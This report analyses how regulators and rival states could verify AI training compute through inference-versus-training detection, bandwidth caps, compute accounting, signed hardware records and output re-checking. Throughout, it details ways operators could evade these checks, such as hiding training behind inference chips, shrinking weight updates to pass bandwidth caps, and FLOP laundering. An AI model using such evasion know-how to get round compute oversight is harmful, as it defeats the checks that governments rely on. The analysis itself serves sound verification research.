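Because generation makes up such a large share of the training compute, a developer could use inference chips to get around a ban on training. Suppose inspectors monitor 95% of a developer's chips and confirm that they do only inference. The developer uses those chips to generate rollouts and sends the best ones to a data center that the inspectors don't know about, where the other 5% of its chips compute the updates. It then loads the new weights onto the monitored chips, which generate more rollouts. Every reading from the monitored site is genuine, but the run might progress about as fast as one conducted openly.

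This requires the hidden 5% of chips to keep up. By the formula above, generation takes 95% of the computation only if the developer trains on about one rollout in 57. But training uses chips more efficiently than decoding does, so in the example with 15 rollouts per pass, 5% of the chips could train on one rollout in eight.

A developer loses little by discarding the other seven rollouts if they would have taught the model little. Among the methods that Gholipour and colleagues reviewed, PODS selects the most useful rollouts after generation, and it reached peak performance at least 1.7 times faster on models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. GRESO predicts which tasks will be uninformative and skips them, which cut the number of rollouts by a factor of 3.35. If a developer who had kept one rollout in eight could cut rollouts by that factor without losing any useful ones, generation's share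 of the computation would fall from 73% to 44%. A developer aiming for efficiency would therefore not choose a 95/5 split, but might accept one to get some use out of chips that can't openly train.

The split also doesn't help with pre-training, which needs a backward pass for nearly every token. A 100-day pre-training run would take about five and a half years on 5% of the chips. A developer with a strong base model could keep improving it, but one who needs a new base model would have to wait or hide more chips.

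Finally, inspectors could catch the rollouts by recomputing a sample of the site's outputs with the declared model, since text from a secret and constantly changing model shouldn't match. Early prototypes of such checks tolerated mismatches in about 1% of tokens, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. Proponents of the 95/5 argument reply that this tolerance could let 1% of the outputs through, which might be all the hidden site needs. But the tolerance applied to the tokens in each answer, and an answer from another model would differ in many more than one token out of a hundred. The check would be weakest early in a run, when the secret model still resembles the declared one. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can reproduce the outputs of modern inference software bit for bit if it knows certain details of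 how the software ran. If that holds in large deployments, the tolerance could shrink to almost zero.

### Limiting bandwidth to prevent training

Inspectors could also cap the data rate of each rack's connection. Conventional training moves huge gradients between racks, while a language service moves mostly text, so a low cap might block training without slowing the service. In the earlier example, an H100 that serves 64 users generates about 1,400 tokens per second. A rack with 100 of these chips would send out roughly 0.6 MB of text per second, so a cap of 1 MB per second would be enough. At that rate, exchanging the 140 GB of gradients for a 70-billion-parameter model once would take 39 hours, and a run of 10,000 batches would take 44 years.

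Operators can get around some of this with DiLoCo, which needs far fewer exchanges. For reinforcement learning, they only need to send new weights to the inspected racks, not gradients. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 GB. A link of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 MB per second, so the transfer takes about 27 minutes. That is tolerable if a training step takes about as long, or if the developer can train on rollouts from slightly outdated weights.

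The operator can also send much less data. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weight changes in a step disappear when the software rounds the weights to BF16, the two-byte number format that the chips compute with, because the changes are smaller than the gap between neighboring numbers in that format. Sending only the weights that changed reduced the traffic more than a hundredfold, and the receiver ended up with exactly the same model. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar saving, also without loss.

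LoRA can also make weight updates smaller. An update of rank r to a square weight matrix with d rows has 2dr numbers instead of d². With d = 8,192 and r = 16, this is 0.4% as many numbers, so an update to the whole model would take up about 0.8 GB.

| What the operator sends | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 MB per second | 1,000 updates at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights (200 GB) | 27 minutes | 56 hours | 6.3 years |
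| Only changed weights (2 GB) | 16 seconds | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| Low-rank update (0.8 GB) | 6 seconds | 13 minutes | 9 days |

A limit of 1 MB per second would stop an operator who sent complete weights, but it would delay a more careful one by only a few weeks. A limit of 100 KB per second would raise the last two figures to 231 and 93 days, but it would be too low for the busy rack in the example. Services that take in images, video or screenshots need far more bandwidth than text services do, and an operator could hide new weights in that traffic. A bandwidth limit therefore works well against conventional training across many racks, but it works poorly against reinforcement learning unless the verifier also checks incoming data.

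### What still separates rollouts from customer service

Gholipour and colleagues list several differences between generating rollouts and serving customers. A trainer has the whole batch at the start and cares about when all of it finishes, whereas a service receives requests whenever customers send them and tries to answer each one quickly. Training also repeats the same tasks and keeps changing the weights. They wanted to make rollouts more efficient, so they don't report how reliably an outsider could detect these differences, each of which can also have an innocent explanation.

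| Sign of rollouts | Innocent counterpart | Does the verifier need access to content? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs go to storage or to a trainer | A business customer processing documents in bulk | No, network addresses are enough unless a relay hides the destination |
| Weights change every few minutes or hours | A service switching between customers' fine-tuned models | No, trustworthy hashes of the weights are enough |
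| The same prompt arrives many times | A service that drafts several answers and picks the best | Yes, at least for the device that compares prompts |
| Outputs go to a scoring program or model | A coding assistant that runs tests | Partly, because addresses show the traffic but not that it contains scores |
| Requests start together and chips wait for the last one | Overnight batch jobs | No, timing or power readings are enough |
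| The declared purpose is training | None, if the declaration is honest | Yes, to check a declaration that says otherwise |

An operator can easily disguise where rollouts go by setting up a front company that buys them as an ordinary customer. Repeated prompts are almost as easy to hide. A device could detect them by comparing hashes, without revealing the prompts to the verifier, but the operator could make every hash different by adding a random number to each prompt. Many training methods also record the probability the model gave to each token, which makes the output files larger than plain text. An operator could avoid this by training on text alone, as Sheng and colleagues did.

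Changes to the weights are the most useful sign of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning depends on them, and a service for customers rarely needs a new model every half hour. A rule could require the operator to register the hash of each model it serves and to wait, say, a month before replacing it. This would limit the operator to one round of rollouts per month from the inspected chips. The verifier would need assurance that the weights in use, including any small LoRA weights added on top, are the registered ones.

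An operator can still produce synthetic data with fixed weights. It can have an approved model answer a million problems, keep the correct answers and train another model on them elsewhere. The hash of the weights never changes, and every output matches when inspectors recompute it. The only remaining signs are the prompts, the data's destination and the declared purpose. The verifier has to read the prompts and track the data after it leaves the facility. Even then, a large set of solved problems could be meant for something other than training, such as a textbook.

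### Is the training share worth verifying?

Rahman and Tajdari say the fundamental question for governance is whether a monitored GPU is being used for training. Many proposals would restrict or ban training above some amount of computation and leave inference alone, and they can't work unless someone can tell the two apart. Whether a chip is computing weight updates is also a physical fact, and a verifier can look for traces of it without seeing the operator's data.

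Cankaya expects such totals to be insufficient against covert development. A run's total FLOP and the share of chips used for training reveal little about whether an operator follows rules on, for example, training data or whether people can read a model's reasoning. He would rather have evidence of individual jobs, ideally down to their input and output tokens. Network taps could provide it. Cankaya and colleagues treat this as raw evidence and leave open which jobs a rule should allow.

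The disagreement is partly about which rule the verifier is enforcing. If states agree not to pre-train larger models, the training share is worth verifying, because pre-training consists almost entirely of forward and backward passes and a developer could not use the 95/5 split to hide it. If states agree to stop improving their models, the training share is a poor measure, because a developer could truthfully report that 95% of its chips did only inference even if all of them were working on the next model.

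Cankaya's alternative is far more demanding for the operator, since tokens include customers' conversations and trade secrets. It also doesn't settle how to classify a rollout, so someone still has to decide whether a rule against training covers text that an approved model generated but nobody has trained on yet. The AI Act counts synthetic data toward the model trained on it, which works when a developer keeps honest records. A rival state would have to trace the text from the chips that generated it to the chips used to train on it, and it may not be able to find the second group.

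## How can the scale of a training run be estimated?

A rule that applies only to large training runs requires someone to estimate how much computation each run used. The two standard methods, one based on the model and the other on the chips, are simple multiplications that usually agree within a factor of two when the developer is honest. Catching a dishonest developer is harder, because an outsider can count chips fairly easily but can't easily tell how much computation each one did.

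### Two ways to calculate the total

The model-based estimate is the formula from the start of the report,

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The verifier needs to know the model's architecture and the size of its training data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the formula against a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while the detailed calculation, which included attention over long texts, gave 4.06 × 10^25. Their study was written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

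The hardware-based estimate is

C = number of chips × time × peak rate × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak rate that the run achieves. The peak rate is on the chip's datasheet, and a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Utilization usually has to come from the developer, but Erben and colleagues consider it less sensitive than the architecture or dataset size.

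Suppose a run needs 10^26 FLOP and uses chips with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100, and that each chip achieves 40% of its peak. One chip then performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so the run needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

### How an error in utilization carries through

The compute estimate is proportional to utilization, so a 10% error in utilization produces a 10% error in the estimate. According to Erben and colleagues, language-model training typically achieves utilization between 20% and 60%. A verifier who knew only that 29,000 chips had trained a model for 100 days could therefore put the run anywhere between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the legal threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the verifier couldn't tell whether the run had exceeded it.

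Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models whose developers had published the necessary figures. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. This shows only how well the methods agree when developers have no obvious reason to lie.

The two estimates may also agree because they use the same information. Developers usually calculate utilization from the number of tokens the chips process per second:

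utilization = (6 × N × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak rate)

If utilization is calculated from the declared tokens and put into the hardware formula, the chips and the peak rate cancel out, leaving 6ND, the estimate from parameters and tokens. A developer who trained at 40% utilization could therefore declare half the tokens and a utilization of 20%. The declared chips and dates would be true, the utilization would be within the normal range, and both estimates would give half the real total. To detect this, the verifier needs evidence of utilization that doesn't depend on the declared tokens.

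### The legal thresholds

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. The European Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, to help decide which models count as general-purpose.

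California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as did the 2023 US executive order, which has since been rescinded. The table converts each threshold into the number of H100s that would reach it in 100 days at 40% utilization.

| Rule | Threshold | Chips needed for 100 days | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | 29 | In use |
| EU AI Act, presumption of high impact | 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | In force |
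| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | Rescinded |

The executive order also required companies to report any cluster with a peak rate above 10^20 FLOP per second, the combined peak of about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, a cluster just below that threshold could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because they expected 10^25 to cover more models than regulators could examine. The Commission can change the figure without a new law. A higher threshold also helps verification, because a violator has to hide more chips.

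### What counts toward the total

Even a verifier with perfect records would have to decide which operations to count. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so the rest hardly mattered. The rest now matters much more, and the choice of which operations to count can determine whether a run exceeds a threshold.

**Number formats.** Chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If a verifier assumed 16-bit numbers when the developer had used 8-bit ones, the hardware formula would give about half the true total, while 6ND would be unaffected. Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whatever its format. If a chip's work mixes formats and can't be separated by format, they suggest using the peak rate of the smallest format,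 which tends to overestimate the total.

To save memory, training software often discards the activations from the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. If it recomputes all of them, each token takes 8N operations instead of 6N. The extra operations don't improve the model, but the chips still perform them and use energy doing so.

**Failed runs.** Erben and colleagues would leave experiments and abandoned branches out of a model's training compute, because these don't change the final model's weights. But they use chip time, so a verifier trying to account for everything a site did would need them declared, even though they don't count toward any model's legal total.

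When fine-tuning leaves most of the weights fixed, as in LoRA, the compute drops to about 4N operations per token because the chips can skip the gradients for the fixed weights. It can also be unclear whose total this compute counts toward. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model may become responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify the model and still be below this limit, though the guidelines treat it only as an indication.

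**Rollouts and synthetic data.** Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts meet the second condition, and omitting them can greatly lower the estimate. In AlphaGo Zero, choosing a move by search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the updates would miss 99.8% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data because it meets neither condition. They acknowledge that this conflicts with recital 111 of the AI Act, which counts it.

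**Combined models.** A developer might train ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combine them into a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token. The combined model's training computation could be counted as the sum of the parts, 10^26 FLOP, or as the largest part, 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues prefer the largest part for practical reasons, but admit that developers could use this rule to hide computation. For example, ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would stay below the EU threshold after being combined. If the developer instead merges the weights of several models into a single set, Erben and colleagues would add up the computation spent on each, counting any shared base model only once.

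When a training run is split among several sites, the 6ND estimate still covers the whole run, but a hardware estimate covers only the chips the verifier has counted.

Some of these choices are harmless in a regulation meant only to identify the largest models. Erben and colleagues would even let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the training compute. But a verifier looking for hidden training could not ignore that much compute, because 20% of a 10^26 FLOP run is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold.

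### Compute accounting

Compute accounting starts with the total computation a site could have done, rather than the size of a declared run. The verifier uses sensors to put an upper limit on that total, and the operator must account for nearly all of it with declared workloads. Whatever is left over is the most the operator could have hidden. Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

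Baker and colleagues propose three ways to do this, based on existing research and interviews with experts. All three assume that the verifier has already confirmed the declared workloads, for example by rerunning samples of them on trusted hardware.

| Method | What the sensors establish | How declared work explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient use | Hours during which chips were active | Declared operations, converted to chip-hours at a high utilization |
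| Estimate operations from power | Operations performed | Declared operations, plus a limited allowance for repeated ones |
| Match physical patterns | Hours during which chips were active | Hours in which power or traffic looks as the declared work should |

The first method is the simplest because electricity meters on the servers can show when chips are active, and cameras and seals can protect the meters. The verifier then calculates

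chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

The example run of 10^26 FLOP used about 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. If the verifier assumes that a good operator achieves 50%, the declared operations account for only 56 million of those chip-hours, and the honest operator can't explain the remaining 20%. If the verifier assumes 40%, the honest operator can explain all of them, but an operator who secretly achieves 50% could finish the declared run early and have a fifth of the chip-hours left for another run.

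The method exposes the false declaration described earlier because the verifier ignores the operator's claimed utilization and assumes its own. If the operator declared half the tokens and a utilization of 20%, but the verifier assumed a utilization of 50%, the declared tokens would account for only 40% of the chip-hours.

Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilization achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping honest operators reach it. This approach is more plausible for training than for inference. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, an H100 serving 64 users at once achieves about 20% of its peak rate, while one serving a single user achieves about 0.3%. Both can be legitimate, since some customers pay for quick answers. A verifier who assumed 20% for the single-user service would find almost all of its chip-hours unexplained.

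The second method avoids assumptions about utilization but requires a reliable way to convert energy into operations, which is difficult for the reasons given in the discussion of power sensors. The verifier also has to account for operations that are repeated when an operator recomputes activations instead of storing them. Full recomputation can make up a quarter of the measured operations, so a verifier who allows for it lets an operator who stores activations hide that much undeclared work, while an operator who does recompute can't explain that quarter to a verifier who makes no allowance. Baker and colleagues would require operators to keep recomputation within an agreed ratio, though forbidding it would make training considerably less efficient.

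In the third method, the verifier checks whether each hour looks like the declared work. Kimpson used a current probe to test a similar comparison on one GPU. The method could catch an operator who finishes a declared run unexpectedly fast, if the faster version has a different power pattern. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might compress the work into fewer hours while preserving the pattern, and list this as a problem that still needs study.

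An operator can also cheat by inflating its declarations. It could declare the same job twice, pad the declared code with calculations it never runs, or declare inference whose outputs it can predict with less computation. Baker and colleagues propose countering these tricks by looking for duplicates, inspecting the code for useless work, and checking intermediate results as well as final ones. They expect useless work in the code to be the hardest to detect.

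### How large a run fits into a 5% gap?

Erben and colleagues cite xAI's cluster in Memphis as the first to reach 100,000 H100s, in July 2024. At 40% utilization, a site of that size can perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If the operator can explain 95% of this computation, the remaining 5% is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the output of 5,000 chips over the same period.

| Share that the operator can't explain | Possible hidden run in 100 days | Possible hidden run in a year |
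|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 5% | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 20% | 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

A 5% gap is therefore enough to hide a run above the EU threshold in 100 days, but hiding a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 months. Two such sites working together could do it in half that time. The same gap at a site with a million chips could hide 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Verifiers would have to set the permitted gap according to the total size of an operator's sites, because the same percentage hides more computation when the operator has more chips.

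These figures assume that the hidden run also achieves 40%. If it achieved 60%, the 5% gap would allow 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But the operator could not use all of the gap if the unexplained time were scattered across different chips a few minutes at a time, because a large run needs many chips at once.

Keeping the gap to 5% would be hard. If the verifier assumes 42% utilization when the true figure is 40%, that error alone produces a 5% gap. The two standard estimates in the 23-model comparison differed by 40% on average, eight times as much. Better sensors and direct access to the code could reduce the uncertainty, but the comparison provides no evidence that ordinary estimates are accurate enough.

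### Checking declarations under the AI Act

For declared runs, Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two compute estimates, one from tracking GPU use and one calculated from the model's architecture. The EU's guidelines allow either method, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Under Erben and colleagues' proposal, regulators would compare the geometric mean of the two estimates with the threshold, though the study's annex says harmonic mean. The choice of mean matters if one estimate is false. If a developer reported one correctly and the other at a tenth of its true value, the geometric mean would be 32% of the true figure and the harmonic mean 18%.

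Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold difference between the two estimates as evidence of a violation, but they admit that comparing figures from the same developer can't reliably detect fraud. A regulator could add a third estimate based on the electricity used in training, which the AI Act already requires developers to document. Cloud providers could supply more independent evidence from their billing and network records. These records would give an upper limit on the size of a customer's training run, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. But about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, and a cloud provider may belong to the same company as the developer.

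To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues propose identity checks on large cloud customers and a register of large clusters, compiled from public reports and chip sales. These would show who could carry out a large run, but not whether they did. A regulator could also estimate a run's compute from the model's performance. Larger training runs tend to produce better models, so a model that does unusually well for its declared compute would deserve a closer look. But better data, a more efficient method or distillation from a stronger model could also explain the performance, and the regulator couldn't test a model that the developer never released.

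They also suggest protecting whistleblowers, who could report false or missing declarations. The study reviews these options but does not test them as a system, and concludes that comprehensive verification probably requires new laws or international agreements. Its most thorough option is Shavit's scheme of on-chip logs and inspections, but Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology did not yet exist.

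## What does a record signed by the hardware prove?

A verifier could avoid much of this estimating if chips kept a log of their work that the operator couldn't forge. A signed execution record is a statement of what ran on a chip, signed with a key that the hardware holds and the operator can't read. It can show that a genuine chip loaded a particular program and particular files. The record identifies the program by its hash, which doesn't reveal what the program does, so the record alone can't show whether the program trained a model. Nvidia's chips already sign statements about their firmware and settings, and a few companies have built on these to record whole jobs.

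### One record from start to finish

Suppose an operator declares that it fine-tuned an approved model on an approved dataset. The record of this job depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the owner's operating system. Confidential Computing relies on TEEs, and Nvidia's version needs one on the server's main processor (the CPU) and extends it to the GPU.

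Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together the largely undocumented design of the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The chain of trust starts at the factory, where Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip. Only a small security processor on the chip can access this key. The GPU signs reports with a second key, derived from identities built into the silicon. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its main firmware before running it.

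The hardware also computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads. The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and the measurements. The CPU returns a similar report on the virtual machine that will run the job. The verifier then checks that certificates link the signing keys to the manufacturers, that the signatures match the reports, and that the nonce is the one it just sent, which rules out an old report. Finally, it compares the measurements with reference values for the approved software.

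These reports cover only the software loaded at launch, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. To cover the fine-tuning job as well, that software has to include a logging program. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the company EQTY Lab does this. The hardware keys sign a record of the initial software and certify a session key, a temporary key for this job. The session key then signs the code and data that the job loads later.

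The finished record can contain hashes of the training code, the original model, the dataset and the new weights. The operator gives the verifier the record and access to the files, and matching hashes show that the job used or produced those files.

### From a hash to a property of the job

| What the record establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A program with this hash ran | Whether the program does what its name suggests |
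| A file with this hash went in | Whether the file contains human writing, a model's outputs or disguised weights |
| A file with this hash came out | Whether it is the harmless result that the operator describes |
| This genuine chip took part | What other chips did, or what this chip did outside the record |

An operator could give a training program the name of an inference server, and the signature would still be valid. A verifier who can read the code may notice, but the operator could write the code to hide its purpose. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Even with trustworthy system software, someone has to work out what the job's code does and where in memory its weights and data are. The operator could also disguise the trained weights in the output by encoding them in a file that looks like something else.

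Rice's theorem also sets a theoretical limit. No general method can read an arbitrary program and always decide whether it has a given behavior. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI jobs, which consist mostly of simple operations on large blocks of numbers. They suggest that the operator could write its jobs in a restricted framework that doesn't offer forbidden operations. They also suggest that a trusted processor could log each operation as it happens and recompute a random part of the result, so that nobody has to predict what the program will do.

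A log of every operation would be large. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each chip runs ten kernels (small GPU programs) per second and that describing each one takes 1 KB, so 100,000 chips would add 1 GB to the log every second. Ten kernels per second seems far too low. In the earlier inference example, a pass through 80 layers takes 42 milliseconds, so even one kernel per layer would mean about 1,900 per second. Repeated sequences in the log would need heavy compression.

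### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues outline a system in which chips produce a certificate for every job. The system relies on secure boot to keep unapproved system software from running. When the operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where the weights, training data and user data will be. The system software compares this declaration with the code and with what happens while the job runs. In training, for example, the weights should be involved in the exchanges between chips and be the main output at the end.

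The system software could run these checks itself. The verifier could instead run secret tests inside a TEE, with the result limited to a few bits so that the tests can't extract the operator's data. Or the chips could sign a log that the verifier examines later on a trusted cluster. The same three options would work for testing whether a model or dataset follows the rules.

An operator could still withhold an incriminating certificate. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that each chip track how many certificates it has issued in a counter that can only increase. If the verifier requests the count with a new nonce and gets 57, but the operator has handed over only 56 certificates, one is missing. The chip could also run at reduced speed until the verifier confirms that it has the latest certificate.

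These measures work only while the approved software is running. Owners can often turn off secure boot, so Baker and colleagues would remove that option or make its use detectable. They also consider clusters that mix compliant chips with chips that keep no log. A chip without a log could exchange data without leaving a record, or a compromised CPU could send unrecorded instructions to a compliant chip. To prevent this, each chip could require a certificate from every chip it connects to, or the controlling CPU could list every chip's identity in the job's certificate. Showing that a building contains no other chips requires evidence about the whole site.

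### Combining receipts from many chips

A frontier run takes thousands of chips, so the verifier needs one statement that covers all of them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called the guarantee processor, which monitors the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip and signs "receipts" for the results. The design would be open so that rival states could inspect it. In April 2025 it was still a proposal, and the prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measured power.

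Suppose three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model. Their guarantee processors can combine the receipts for these amounts into one for 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then turn that into a statement that the model took less than 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. The verifier sees only this last statement, not the exact total.

Adding up totals would count some work twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, B's receipt shows a total of 3,000. Adding A's own 2,000 would give 5,000. To avoid this, each guarantee processor in Petrie and Aarne's method keeps a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. It sends this list with any data, and the receiving processor keeps the higher number for each chip. Both lists then show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A list for a million chips takes about 30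 MB, which is negligible next to 140 GB of gradients.

The total is an upper limit because it includes everything a chip did since its last restart that could have affected the result. The one exception, which matters for reinforcement learning, is that the total omits the work of a chip that generates only discarded rollouts, because that chip sends nothing on.

### Computation disguised as training data

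Restarting the chips can also hide part of a run. Guarantee processors can count only the operations they observe, and they cannot distinguish partly trained weights from other new data. An operator could stop a run after 6 × 10^24 FLOP, restart the chips to reset the counters, and load the partly trained weights labelled as training data. After another 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the receipt would show only the second half of the run, which is well below the EU threshold, although the total would be above it. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering".

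Under this proposal, the guarantee processors would hash all data from outside and add the hashes to the list. An auditor could inspect samples of a dataset and sign its hash to confirm that people had written it. This would exclude synthetic data, which developers use legitimately, but it could perhaps be accepted with its own receipt if chips with guarantee processors had generated it.

A waiting period for new data could replace audits. If each run were limited to 10^26 FLOP and data had to wait three months, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months. They think a delay of a few seconds might be enough for several runs in parallel, but that seems optimistic because sites using DiLoCo exchange data so rarely.

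Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in without an explanation, as long as the processors log the running total. This allowance would have to be very small. By the earlier estimate, the rollouts that accounted for most of the gains in Sheng and colleagues' experiment on math problems would take up only about 33 MB.

Receipts also don't cover computation outside the system. If the operator can move unencrypted weights to ordinary chips, it can train them further there without adding to the recorded total. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting conservative limits for exported models to allow for this.

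### What Nvidia's chips sign today

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything in the result of a GPU check. The result includes the chip's model and identity, its driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements match the reference values, whether the nonce matches, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. It doesn't include the job, the AI model, power draw, memory use or utilization, so it doesn't supply the signed telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would need. A monitoring program inside a TEE could perhaps request those readings and sign them with a session key, but someone would have to build and test it.

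Nvidia advertises that its checks confirm systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". The list supports the first two claims. It supports the third only if "as intended" means running approved firmware with approved settings, which a chip can do while secretly training a model.

Support for groups of chips has improved quickly. The H100 left its main memory and the NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the lack of support for multi-GPU jobs as the central limitation, and described TEEs as better suited to small checks than to full frontier runs. But by August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described encrypted NVLink connections on Nvidia's next generation of chips. Google Cloud's software accepts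 reports from several GPUs and the switches between them, and Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends firmware checks to network cards. Firmware reports from every device in a cluster would still not describe a training run. That would also require something like workload certificates or receipts.

### Who has to be trusted

Intel describes an arrangement in which two independent services check the hardware, Intel's for the CPU and Nvidia's for the GPU. Nvidia's service compares each GPU's measurements with reference values that Nvidia also stores. Because Nvidia makes the chip, issues its keys, supplies the reference values and runs the service, a rival state would have to trust an American company at every step. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the authority to approve firmware from the manufacturer to the verifier.

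Confidential Computing is also designed to protect against the cloud provider rather than the customer. The customer's virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. Researchers have found security flaws in both AMD's and Intel's versions of Confidential Computing. An operator under verification may own the server and also write the code in the virtual machine, so the logging program has to resist tampering by the operator.

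The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging to probe its connections. A state with thousands of chips to practice on could attempt such attacks, and if it extracted one chip's key, it could sign false records that appear to come from that chip. Petrie and Aarne think software that relies on TEEs may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to break it would be hard to hide, but probably not against a sophisticated opponent with unrestricted physical access.

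Repairs could be expensive. Manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws with updates, but usually not flaws in the hardware itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Systems that issue such records

EQTY Lab has demonstrated records for a complete AI pipeline, which its employee Tina Morrison presented in a talk (*Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*). The records covered the training, tuning, benchmarks and inference of MindEye 2, a research model that reconstructs images from brain scans, on Intel and Nvidia chips in North Carolina. An auditor could confirm the benchmark results without repeating the work or seeing the data. Morrison put the overhead at 10% of the computation, which is the company's own figure, and did not say how many chips the demonstration used. She also said the certificates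 add proof of "governance, correctness, and computation". Signed hashes can support the claim about computation, but the claim about correctness depends on what someone has checked about the hashed code and data.

Petrie and Aarne name Mithril Security as another company working on records of how a model was trained. Baker and colleagues mention a limited open-source version of workload certificates. In a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing to test a model confidentially, which is a much smaller task than recording how a developer trained one.

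Customers of the largest AI services can't yet get such records. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the programming interfaces of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI and found none that offers inference with a signed record of the model and its environment. Google and Amazon rent out trusted execution environments, but don't offer them through their AI model interfaces. *Beyond Training* estimates that if a regulator required signed inference within two to three years, companies could comply by adapting existing infrastructure.

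## Can a verifier check that the declared model produced the outputs?

A verifier can rerun the declared model on some of the operator's prompts and compare the results with the recorded outputs. Unlike relying on a signed execution record, this doesn't require the verifier to trust the operator's hardware or understand what a hashed program does. But the verifier needs access to the model's weights, and rerunning the model often produces slightly different text even when the operator was honest. Methods from 2025 tolerate these differences. A method from June 2026 eliminates them if the verifier knows enough about how the operator ran the model.

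### Repeating a sample of the work

The operator logs every prompt and output, along with the model version and settings, and commits to the log. The verifier then checks entries picked at random. As calculated earlier, 3,200 reliable checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator who has falsified 0.1% of the entries, however long the log is.

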